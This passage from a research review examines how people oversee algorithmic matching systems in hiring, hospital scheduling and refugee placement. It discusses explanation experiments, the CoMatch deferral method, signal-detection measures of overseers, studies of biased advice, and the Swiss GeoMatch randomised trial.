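The Maastricht group has since built a better model, described in *OKRA* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2025). It combines CVs and vacancy texts with structured data such as skills and driving licences, and it ranked matches substantially better than six alternatives on two datasets. It can also produce separate positive and negative explanations for the candidate and the company, which would address the problem of weights that don't show whether a factor counts for or against a match. But all the models the group tested favoured candidates and vacancies in urban areas. The group has not yet evaluated the new explanations with users, and Schellingerhout was still planning tests with real jobseekers in an interview with Polich (2026), in *Healthy Friction in Job Recommender Systems*.

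A much larger experiment came from Berlin. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 HR managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked three job applicants. They had recreated it from the advertising material of a real recruitment tool. Everyone saw the plain dashboard first and then a version with one of three explanations:

- important features, such as expected salary and work experience;
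- a "what if" statement, for example that the third applicant would come first with five more years of experience;
- the general criteria behind the ranking.

Participants rated both dashboards and judged five statements about each, such as whether the person in second place had more suitable skills. They could answer yes, no or "you can't tell", so random guessing would give 1.67 correct answers on average. The table shows the average number of correct answers without and with each explanation, grouped by how much participants thought they knew about AI.

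| Explanation | Low AI literacy | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35 |
| What if | 2.93 → 2.36 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| General criteria | 2.73 → 2.17 | 2.68 → 2.20 | 2.48 → 2.04 |

Average ratings rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points with all three explanations, but understanding mostly did not improve. The general criteria significantly lowered understanding scores in every group, and the "what if" statements did so among people with low AI literacy. Only people with high AI literacy who saw the important features improved significantly. That result is doubtful because this group had done unusually badly on the plain dashboard.

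People may have done worse on the second dashboard partly because they were tired or bored. That would not explain why they did better with important features than with general criteria, since both were shown second. More likely, the criteria made people think they knew more than the screen showed. For example, someone who knows that a system favors applicants with more than five years of experience still doesn't know how much experience the second applicant has.

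The HR managers preferred dashboards that they understood less well, so designers who ask users whether an explanation is helpful may not learn whether they understand it. The study also raises doubts about counterfactual explanations. In the example of A and B, five changes could each send A to X, and if a single sentence about an applicant's experience confuses people, a list of five changes probably would too. However, Kalff and Simbeck tested how well people read a ranking, and did not ask them to choose an applicant or correct a mistake.

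Another online experiment, *The challenge of understanding explanations for user trust in AI*, varied how a mock system called JobMatcher explained problems built into a job match. The explanations had little effect on people's trust in the algorithm or their understanding of the match.

### Leaving some matches to people

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues built their proposal for deferral into a system called CoMatch. For a pool of n people, it works as follows:

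1. A prediction model gives every person a score for every place.
2. The system chooses a number b, which is how many people it will leave to the human.
3. An optimiser makes n − b matches. It chooses the people and places with the highest total score that the capacity constraints allow.
4. The human matches the other b people to the remaining slots.

In practice, CoMatch keeps the matches with the highest scores, which the researchers describe as the ones it is most confident about. In refugee placement, it would tend to place people with good job prospects and leave officers to place those who have low scores everywhere. High scores are also the most exposed to the winner's curse.

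The third step has another weakness. The optimiser counts only the matches it makes itself, so it does not account for what other people lose when a slot is taken. In the example of A and B with b = 1, it makes a single match and picks the highest score, 0.60 for A at X. This leaves the officer only B and the slot at Y, for a total of 0.80. Had the system matched both people, it would have sent A to Y and reached a total of 1.05. The officer cannot correct this because A's match is already final.

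#### Learning how many people to defer

The best b depends on how good the model and the human are, so CoMatch learns it from experience. It uses UCB1, a standard method for choosing repeatedly between options whose results are uncertain. For each value of b, the system takes the average result so far and adds a bonus of √(2 ln T / v), where T is the total number of rounds and v is how often it has tried that value. It then uses the b with the highest sum. A value tried 100 times gets one tenth of the bonus of a value tried once, so the system explores at first and gradually settles on the values that work best.

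The researchers prove that, with the best b, the human and the system together do at least as well on average as either would alone. The system makes every match when b = 0 and the human does when b = n, so the best b cannot be worse than either of these options. But the best b may itself be 0 or n, in which case the combination adds nothing.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, is compatible with this guarantee. It covers yes-or-no predictions and fixed rules for combining the probabilities that two or more agents give. It shows that any such rule will sometimes do worse than the least accurate agent unless it essentially always follows the same one. CoMatch avoids this limit because it observes results in one setting and adjusts b accordingly, rather than committing to a fixed rule for every possible setting. If the staff or the cases change,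 it has to learn again.

This need for feedback is a serious obstacle in some fields. A hospital knows within days whether a patient came to an appointment, while a refugee agency may wait years for employment results. The researchers ran the learning method for 2,000 rounds, matching a whole pool of people in each. An agency that matched one pool a week would need more than 38 years to complete as many rounds.

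### The appointment experiment

To test CoMatch, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues recruited 856 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They excluded 56 who failed attention checks. The other 800 each completed eight tasks. In a full task, participants assigned 20 patients to ten appointment times at an imaginary hospital, with two places at each time. The aim was to get as many patients as possible to attend.

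The screen showed a grid with patients as rows and appointment times as columns. A darker green cell meant the patient was more likely to come. Participants could see the remaining places and a running score for their assignment, and they could revise it until they submitted it or two minutes had passed. The number of patients they had to match ranged from 5 to 20. CoMatch had already matched the others, and the screen did not show those patients or their appointments.

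The researchers gave participants better information than the system had. The system had only each patient's type, one of three, so it gave everyone of the same type the same score. For one type, the Monday morning score was always 0.40, but in the data the researchers generated, about six in ten of these patients had a true chance below 0.10 or above 0.90. Participants could tell these patients apart because the colours showed each patient's true chance.

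The paper plots the average results without giving the numbers, but their order is clear. The system did worst on its own, people on their own did better, and the combination did best when the system matched two of the 20 patients and people matched the other 18.

The results also depended on who was doing the matching. The researchers ranked participants by performance and repeated the analysis for each group.

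| Participants | Best number of patients to leave to them |
|---|---|
| Best 40 per cent | 20 |
| Middle 20 per cent | 15 |
| Weakest 40 per cent | 18 |

The best participants did better when they matched every patient themselves. The figure of 18 for the weakest participants seems high, since one would expect the software to do more of their work. However, their results were poor with almost any large number of patients, so the larger values differed little. The figure also depends on how unfinished tasks were handled. In the main analysis, patients whom a participant had not matched received a random free slot. When those patients were left without an appointment instead, the best number for the weakest group fell to 10.

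Time pressure explains much of the benefit. With 20 patients and two minutes, a participant had six seconds per patient, and people left more patients unmatched as the number of patients grew. Participants who finished every task got close to the best possible results, even with all 20 patients. A hospital with the same problem might do just as well by giving its staff another minute.

The experiment is convincing evidence that a person with better information can gain from handing over part of a large task. It is less informative about what overseers contribute in practice. The participants' advantage was that they had accurate numbers, and if the researchers had given those numbers to the optimiser, it would have found the best assignment without help. An officer who knows that A's brother has a job to offer in X must do two things the participants never had to do: recognise that the fact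 matters, and then judge how much it changes A's chance of work.

Participants also never saw a complete set of recommended matches that they could accept or change, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether deferral works better than review. To compare the two directly, researchers could give two groups the same information and time, ask one to review a full set of matches and the other to complete a partial set, and score the final assignments.

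Deferral would not remove the need for oversight. Even when CoMatch leaves 18 patients to a person, nobody checks the other two matches. If a wrong register entry gave somebody a very high score, CoMatch would probably make that match itself instead of deferring it. Under Article 14, a high-risk system would still need a way for people to notice and reverse such a match. The researchers want future systems to decide which cases to defer as well as how many. A placement agency could usefully start by deferring cases where officers are likely to know something that the data lacks, such as those involving family ties or serious illness.

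### Explaining a whole assignment

Few experiments have tested explanations of an assignment that an optimiser made for a whole group. *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (2025) reports one that comes close, in which participants answered questions about work schedules either by hand or with an explanation tool. On the hardest question, only 29 per cent gave a correct schedule. Some people who worked by hand found cheaper schedules than the tool did at first, because its algorithm did not always find the best solution. When people can find better schedules than the software, an interface that lets them try their own alternatives may improve both the result and their understanding of it.

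An agency can also make the assignment easier to understand. Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Interpretability*, showed people two equally good ways of packing items into bins and asked which was easier to follow. People's choices were related to three features: simple combinations of items, an orderly layout, and similarity to a solution produced by a simple rule of thumb. Matching problems often have several equally good assignments, so a system could pick the clearest one without lowering the total score. This might reduce officers' confusion, but a tidy-looking assignment could also make them less inclined to check it.

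## Experiments on whether overseers catch wrong recommendations

Most experiments on human oversight study single decisions, such as whether to hire an applicant or approve a loan. Each recommendation is right or wrong by itself, so researchers can count how many wrong ones people catch. The same counting method works for matching, but some of the findings don't apply, because a recommendation can be right for the group and look wrong for the person whose file the overseer is reviewing.

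### Counting good and bad overrides

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and two overseers each override 20.

| | First overseer | Second overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 8 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Adherence rate | 80% | 80% |
| Correct decisions in total | 84 | 68 |

Only the first overseer can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Choosing 20 recommendations at random would, on average, give the same results as the second overseer, who made fewer correct decisions than the 80 that accepting every recommendation would have produced.

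Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose assessing overseers with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from background noise. Sensitivity (d′) is how well an overseer distinguishes wrong recommendations from right ones. Response bias, measured by the criterion (c), is how readily the overseer reports an error for a given amount of evidence.

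Let H be the share of wrong recommendations that the overseer overrides, and F the share of right ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve (0.50 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1). The first overseer has H = 0.60 and F = 0.10, so d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. The second has 0.20 for both, so d′ is 0. A higher c means that the overseer needs more evidence before overriding. It is about 0.5 for the first overseer and 0.8 for the second.

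An overseer can catch more errors without getting any better at recognising them. If the first overseer became more suspicious but kept the same sensitivity, they might catch 16 wrong recommendations and override about 20 right ones. Catching four more errors at the expense of 12 more mistaken overrides is worthwhile only if missing an error is more than three times as bad as a mistaken override, as it probably is for a family that needs a dialysis unit.

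The same overseer can also do harm when the system is usually right. If only five of 100 recommendations are wrong, an overseer with H = 0.60 and F = 0.10 catches three errors but overrides nine or ten right recommendations. That leaves roughly 89 correct decisions, compared with 95 without intervention. An overseer who knew how rarely the system was wrong could demand more evidence before overriding, but few overseers have that information.

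Langer, Baum and Schlicker also count unfair outputs as errors, and point out that researchers then have to choose a standard of fairness. Suppose a tool shortlists one woman and four men for a job, and one in five qualified applicants is a woman. The list is fair if it should match the proportion of women among qualified applicants, but unfair if it should have equal numbers of women and men. A recruiter who changes the list to make the numbers more equal would be correcting an error under the second standard but introducing one under the first.

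Tests of overseers need two further adjustments for matching. Moving A to X lowers the predicted total by 0.25, while swapping two people with identical scores leaves it unchanged, yet each would count as one mistaken override. A test of placement officers should therefore also add up how much their overrides lower that total. Testers also need to score the replacement, because with 26 cantons to choose from, an officer who rightly rejects the recommended one may still pick a worse one.

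### Fair and discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played applicants. They added numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for performance at work, and decided how much of a loan to repay.

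The researchers trained two kinds of prediction model on the results. The "fair" models used an applicant's age, education, income and interview score, and the "generic" models also used gender and nationality. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. 460 of them decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The advice came with an explanation that graded each attribute and then gave an overall grade. A man might get two pluses for his gender and a woman two minuses. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

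Participants were no more likely to follow the fair model's advice than the generic model's discriminatory advice. Those who decided alone favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but not the bias over nationality. The generic model led participants to favour men instead and to discriminate against Italians.

Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, so their behaviour was not automation bias in the usual sense. They often went against the advice and still passed on its bias, which means a low adherence rate is no better evidence of careful oversight than a high one. In a summary of the study, the European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

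The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the explanations, because everyone who had advice also saw the grades. It does show that making discrimination visible did not stop it from influencing people. This may be partly because the researchers paid participants according to how well the chosen applicants had done. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, whichever model it came from, so someone who resisted the generic model out of fairness could lose pay.

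These overseers had what Sterz and colleagues call "epistemic access" but not necessarily "fitting intentions". In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been correct.

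### Biased recommendations on equally good CVs

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much closer adherence. They analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people in the United States, who had four minutes per round to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded rounds in which a participant chose him. In every remaining round, the participant had therefore picked two people from one group and one from the other.

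The first round had no recommendations. The other three had simulated AI recommendations with no, moderate or severe racial bias. The researchers based the moderate level on how three language models had ranked similar CVs. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
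|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and departed only slightly from severe bias. In some conditions, even those who rated the recommendations as poor shifted their choices towards them.

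The experiment is strong evidence that biased advice can produce biased decisions, but weaker evidence about whether people can recognise a wrong recommendation. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so no choice among them was bad in a single round, and using the recommendation to break the tie was reasonable under time pressure. The unfairness appears only across many decisions, as it would if a matching system broke every tie between two similar refugees in favour of one nationality.

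Before choosing, some participants took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13 per cent in this group and suggests that companies could include such tests in hiring training. This suggestion seems premature, because none of the paper's direct comparisons between people who took the test before choosing and those who took it afterwards was statistically significant.

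The participants were also not recruiters. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment went against the advice they received far more often, but the applicants they assessed also differed visibly in education, income and interview score. Either the participants' profession or these differences in the applicants could explain the gap.

Evidence from working recruiters is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, recruiters could look at a list of recommended candidates or go straight to the CV database. Recruiters working alone produced lists fairer to women and men than the system's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves.

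But the recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often according to how difficult a vacancy seemed, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed from the start. The database also hid candidates' names and gender. And these recruiters looked for people the system had missed, rather than only approving or rejecting a list.

### When checking costs less than trusting

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) offered a reason why explanations help in some experiments and not in others. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking a recommendation against the effort of trusting it, so an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking the easier option.

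Suppose a recruiter expects one recommendation in ten to be wrong, and catching an error saves 30 minutes of later work. Checking a recommendation then saves three minutes of later work on average. If the check takes five minutes, the recruiter saves time by trusting the system. If the explanation points to the line in the CV that settles the question and the check takes one minute, checking saves time. An explanation that takes two minutes to read and doesn't shorten the check gives the recruiter another reason to skip the check.

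This account fits the 2023 paper's finding, which Wilson and colleagues cite, that explanations are more valuable for difficult tasks because they can save more effort. It also helps explain the Joint Research Centre's results. Two minuses next to "female" showed participants how the model had treated an applicant's gender, but did not make it easier to find out who would do the job better.

How information is presented can make errors easier to find. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. The information they received beforehand and the design of the display both significantly affected how well they detected errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poor interfaces, too little time and lack of training among the reasons overseers miss relevant cues.

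A longer account of a system's reasoning is not necessarily easier to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five language models as the overseers. The models reviewed restaurant recommendations, each shown with a description of the checks behind it, and the descriptions varied in detail. Evidence of any error was always on the screen, and the models caught at least 99 per cent of errors on average, however long the description was. But with more detail, some models rejected more of the correct recommendations. In the worst case, the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58 to 96 per cent, while the rates for the two frontier models barely changed.

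People may react differently, and the usual worry is that detailed explanations make them too trusting. Still, the longer descriptions would have seemed harmless if the researchers had counted only the errors caught. Mistaken rejections fell sharply when the researchers labelled each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described. A placement screen could easily do the same by labelling every fact about housing or language classes with the town it concerns.

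To check a recommendation, an overseer also needs information that did not come from the system. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say, although AI had often helped to define the job requirements, write the interview scoring guide and summarise the candidates. A recruiter who checks a ranking against a summary from the same software may miss a mistake that appears in both.

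### What an overseer of a match can check

The argument about the effort of checking applies more to some information in matching than to other information, because a screen can show facts, forecasts and claims about the whole group side by side.

| What the screen shows | How an overseer could check it |
|---|---|
| The candidate has a forklift licence | Find it in the CV or ask for a copy |
| A's native language is French | Compare the register with another document, or ask A |
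| Y has the medical care that A needs | Telephone the clinic |
| A's chance of work in Y is 0.50 | Impossible for A alone |
| Moving A to X lowers the total by 0.25 | Solve the problem again, using the same scores |
| No other assignment of these 500 people has a higher total | Impossible by hand, but another program can do it |

An explanation can make the first three checks much faster by putting the fact next to its source, but it cannot do the same for the score. If A goes to Y and finds no job, a score of 0.50 may still have been right. Even with outcomes for 100 people with that score, an overseer could easily miss an error of 0.05. If the score were exactly right for all of them and their outcomes were independent, anywhere from 40 to 60 would usually find work.

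Software can use shadow prices to verify that an assignment has the highest possible total score. It does if each person's recommended place gives them the highest score after subtracting each place's shadow price, and every place with free slots has a shadow price of zero. For 500 single people and 26 cantons, this takes 13,000 comparisons, which a computer can do easily but an officer can't realistically do by hand. Passing this test would only mean that the optimiser had correctly maximised the total of the scores it was given, so an assignment based on scrambled nationality codes could also pass.

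Officers will therefore benefit most from an explanation that helps them check facts and requirements. If the screen mainly gives reasons to trust the score, they can do little more than decide whether to believe it. Checking the forecasts is a job for the agency's analysts.

### Making people decide first

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can rely on a recommendation, for example by requiring them to enter their own decision first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and concluded that they can reduce over-reliance. Deciding first gives people a view to compare with the recommendation, so they may be less likely to look only for reasons to agree with it.

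An independent judgement is also valuable in itself. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems. Combining human and AI diagnoses gave more accurate results than using either alone, because people and AI systems made different kinds of errors. That advantage shrinks if people see the AI's answer first and copy its mistakes.

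In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people in Britain to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some participants had no help. Others saw an AI recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time. A final group had tools for examining the evidence but no recommendation.

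Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. The groups differed in their criterion, which here is how much evidence people needed before saying that the theme was there. It was 0.19 lower with a recommendation than with no help, and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. People who examined the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same criterion as those without help. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion.

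People without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. If the same ratio held in a placement agency, an officer who now spends three minutes on a case would need five. The extra time did not improve overall accuracy. A "hit" in this experiment meant finding a theme, not catching an AI error, so the lower criterion is only indirect evidence about oversight.

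Asking officers to decide before they see the recommendation creates a particular problem in matching. An officer placing A would sensibly choose X, where A's score is higher, but the system would recommend Y because of B. The two would disagree although neither had made a mistake, and the officer might become attached to the first choice. After hundreds of such cases, officers would learn that disagreement is not evidence of a mistake. Asking them only for family or medical constraints before showing the recommendation would avoid this.

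### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the meta-analysis behind the general finding that people with AI beat people alone, but don't beat whichever of the two does better alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updated it in October 2026, using AI agents to search for new studies, read them and extract the results. The differences in the table are in standard deviations, so 0.50 means the combination did better by half the usual spread of results.

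| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Results included | 370 | 1,955 |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The last figure for 2026 rests on only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The agreement between the two analyses is more convincing because they share almost no studies. It also weakens one reason for optimism, which is that *Confirmation bias* reported no average loss among the 2022 and 2023 studies.

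The 2026 analysis links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. People can get such gains by following a better system more often, without noticing any of its mistakes, which weakens the support for explanations. Splitting the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons, which gives some support to deferral. These are exploratory findings about differences between studies, so other features of the experiments could explain them. The 2026 analysis also excludes simple predictive models, and the models used in refugee matching are closer to the systems in the 2024 analysis.

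Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the 2024 result is too pessimistic. They re-examined its 74 studies and found that only ten had any condition in which participants were told the correct answer after each case. In a typical study, people did 30 tasks in one session without practice or feedback, so they had no way to learn when to trust the AI.

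With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30. The second estimate comes from only 24 results, and its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true difference could be zero. None of the studies directly compared feedback with no feedback, and Berger and colleagues say experiments that do are needed before anyone can conclude that feedback is the cause.

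The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

If explanations need feedback to be useful, refugee placement is a difficult case. Berger and colleagues warn that late or noisy feedback obstructs learning, and employment results are both. Recruiters find out sooner whether a candidate got the job, but they rarely learn how a rejected candidate would have performed.

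A test with planted errors that officers are able to check could double as training if the agency told officers immediately after each decision whether they were right. The agency could calculate each officer's sensitivity to see whether it improved, but this training would not teach officers to predict employment.

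## Field trials in public agencies and recruitment

Field trials test a system in an agency's daily work, where decisions affect families and jobseekers, while participants in a laboratory experiment know that theirs will not. The main field trial in refugee placement is the Swiss trial of GeoMatch. An earlier Swiss experiment gave predictions to caseworkers in job offices. The Danish job portal Jobindex also has more than two years of records on how its recruiters use recommendations.

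### How the Swiss trial worked

Bansak and colleagues ran what they believe is the first randomised trial of algorithmic refugee matching. Between January 2020 and June 2023, Swiss placement officers entered 2,096 eligible cases into the tool, and a computer assigned each to one of two arms with equal probability. In the treatment arm, GeoMatch recommended a canton. It predicted the share of the first three years that each adult would spend in work, and used the minimum-discord rule to allow for later arrivals. In the control arm, the computer drew a canton at random from those with a free slot. This was close to normal practice, because the authority distributes refugees by population and nationality quotas without considering their job prospects.

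The researchers divided the trial's quota into two identical halves, so the arms never competed for slots and each sent the same proportion of people to Zurich, Jura and every other canton. Any gain therefore had to come from changing who went where rather than from sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs. In the example of A and B, both arms would fill one slot at X and one at Y. The optimiser would always reach a total of 1.05, while a random draw would reach 1.05 half the time and 0.80 the other half, or 0.925 on average.

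Officers saw the same screen in both arms of the trial, and neither they nor the refugees knew which procedure had selected the canton. Employment data came from a government register that employers report to, so nobody had to judge the outcomes.

Cases were eligible if they had gone through the fast-track asylum procedure, had received protection, included an adult, and had no legal or medical reason to live in a particular canton. Such "free" cases made up about a third of the adults that the authority placed through this procedure. The main analysis covers the first 2,000 cases with three years of complete records, 1,001 of them in the treatment arm. The average age was 28. Women made up 16 per cent of the people, and more than half of the people came from Afghanistan.

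### Employment over three years

The main outcome was the share of months in which a case's adults were in work during the first three years.

| Cases placed in | Share of months employed, random canton | Gain with optimised canton | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 22.3% | +2.2 points | 0.05 to 4.3 |
| 2021–2023 | 22.0% | +2.7 points | 0.4 to 5.0 |
| 2022–2023 | 22.3% | +3.9 points | 1.1 to 6.7 |

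These figures compare everybody in one arm with everybody in the other, including cases where an officer overrode the recommendation. Over 36 months, a gain of 2.2 points comes to about 24 extra days of work. The evidence for the overall gain is fairly weak because the interval almost reaches zero. When the researchers counted each adult separately instead of averaging within cases, the gain was 1.95 points and the interval ran from −0.10 to 4.01.

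The treatment and control arms barely differed in the first year, but the gap then widened. In the 36th month, at least one adult had a job in 47.7 per cent of control cases, and the share was 5.2 points higher in the treatment arm. Treatment also raised by 5.6 points the share of cases in which somebody kept a single job for at least six months. The effect on whether anybody had worked at all was smaller and could have been due to chance.

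The larger gain in 2022 and 2023 calls for some caution because the researchers had not planned to compare these years with the earlier ones. They did have a prior reason for the comparison, having warned in their analysis plan that the pandemic could weaken the predictions. The difference between the two periods was statistically significant after adjustment for the refugees' characteristics (p = 0.039) but not before it (p = 0.070). The pandemic is a plausible explanation, but these data alone can't confirm it.

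The same people built and evaluated GeoMatch. Blinding and register data limit how much this could have affected the result, and the researchers registered their analysis plan before they received the employment data.

The trial also provides a check on the scores. For the 2022 and 2023 placements, the models predicted a gain of 3.0 points, and the measured gain was 3.9. This is reassuring given the debate about the winner's curse, but the interval around the measured gain is wide enough that the true gain could be well below the prediction. For 2020 and 2021, the models also predicted a gain, but the trial found no clear one.

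Bansak and colleagues assume that matching costs 50 Swiss francs per adult to run, including officers' time, and estimate a net benefit to the government of about 1,300 francs over three years. They leave out the cost of developing the tool. On these figures, an agency could afford to give officers more time per case if the extra review caught mistakes.

#### No measure of what the officers added

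Officers reviewed the recommendations in both arms, so the trial tested optimised recommendations against random ones. It cannot show complementarity because it did not compare officers using the software with the software alone. It also had no arm in which officers chose a canton without a recommendation, so it does not support even the weaker claim that the tool made officers better at choosing.

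Officers overrode about 35 of the 1,001 optimised recommendations, too few to measure the effect of overriding. Even if each override had raised the family's share of months in work by 20 percentage points, the average for the whole arm would have risen by only 0.7 points, far too little for a trial of this size to detect.

### What an adherence rate of 97 per cent can mean

Officers followed 96.5 per cent of the optimised recommendations and 97.3 per cent of the random ones. They overrode about 35 optimised recommendations and 27 random ones, a difference that could be due to chance. If officers could recognise cantons with poor job prospects, they should have overridden more of the random recommendations than the optimised ones.

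One reading is that the officers could not tell the two kinds of recommendation apart and accepted whatever appeared on the screen. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity to employment prospects was about zero. This should worry an agency that relies on officers to notice when the predictions fail, because the control arm resembles a complete breakdown of the prediction model. In that arm, the software drew cantons at random within the quotas, regardless of job prospects, and officers still accepted nearly all of its recommendations.

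The other reading is that the officers had no reason to distinguish optimised cantons from random ones. The authority normally placed free cases at random within quotas, so a random canton was not a mistake by its rules. Officers had also screened out families with known ties or medical needs before entering a case. The remaining overrides often concerned similar circumstances that required a particular canton, and such circumstances should be equally common in both arms. The average advantage of an optimised canton was less than one month of work in three years, which nobody could reliably spot in a single file, and the officers worked from a register without education or job history.

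The second reading fits the recorded reasons better, but it doesn't show that the officers checked carefully. Someone who accepted every recommendation except in cases with an obvious family tie would produce the same figures. The officers may have done their job, which did not include judging employment prospects. The adherence rate is therefore poor evidence of either automation bias or effective oversight.

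The trial did not include deliberate errors, such as a recommendation of Bern for a man whose wife and children already live in Geneva. Such errors could help distinguish between the two readings.

#### What a trial of explanations would need

Bansak and colleagues did not vary the explanations, so the trial cannot show what effect a different screen would have had. With an explanation, officers might have overridden more or fewer recommendations, or the same number for better reasons.

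Adding explanations to this trial would have been difficult. An employment score next to each canton would often have revealed which cases were in the control arm, because many randomly drawn cantons would have had low scores. A template that avoided this would have had to contain very little information, or false reasons for a random draw.

A later trial could instead give every officer optimised recommendations and randomise whether the screen explains them. By a rough calculation, 750 cases with explanations and 750 without would usually be enough to detect a doubling of the override rate from 3 to 6 per cent. It would be harder to find out whether the additional overrides helped. The 750 cases with explanations would include only about 45 overrides, too few to separate their effect on employment from all the other reasons people find or lose work. Planted errors would again be the practical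 way to measure whether the overrides helped.

### A weakness that officers could not have seen

The estimated gains for refugees placed in 2020 and 2021 were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The trial began a few weeks before the pandemic reached Switzerland, and the models were trained on data from earlier years. Many restaurants and hotels, which had been common first employers of refugees, closed or stopped hiring. People placed in 2020 spent nearly all of their first year under pandemic restrictions, compared with about 1 per cent for people placed in 2022.

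To see what had gone wrong, the researchers ranked the 26 cantons for each adult by predicted employment and compared the rank of the assigned canton with the person's actual employment. GeoMatch sent people to cantons near the top of their own rankings throughout the trial. But among the people who went to their higher-ranked cantons in 2020 and 2021, a better rank was not associated with more employment. The predictions could not distinguish between the cantons the tool was most likely to recommend. For people placed in 2022 and 2023, a better rank was associated with more employment.

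An officer reviewing cases in 2020 could not have noticed that the ranking had stopped working, because each recommendation named a real canton with a free slot and nothing in the file showed the problem. Three-year results for the first refugees in the trial were not complete until early 2023, a few months before the trial ended, and results for people placed in 2021 came after it ended. The developers retrained the models about every three months, but they could not include outcomes that did not yet exist.

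Earlier results might not have revealed the problem either. Refugees in the control arm worked in only 7 per cent of months during their first year, and employment that year followed almost the same path in both arms, even with all cohorts combined. A dashboard showing employment after 12 months could therefore have looked much the same whether or not the recommendations would eventually help. Bansak and colleagues recommend using outcomes that appear sooner so models can learn faster, but researchers would first have to show that these outcomes predict employment after three years.

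When the government closed shops and restaurants in March 2020, a manager at the authority could have guessed from the news, but not from the dashboard, that models trained on earlier hiring were less reliable. Continuing to use GeoMatch may still have been reasonable, since the usual alternative was a random draw and the trial found no clear loss. But explanations based on the scores would have become misleading. Even an accurate statement that the model ranked Bern above Basel for a particular person would have given an officer little information about where that person was likely to find work.

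Someone needs to monitor the whole system for this kind of problem and decide when its scores are no longer trustworthy. An agency could, for instance, require its analysts to review the model after a sudden fall in vacancies, and add a warning to every officer's screen until the review is finished.

### Caseworkers who ignored the predictions

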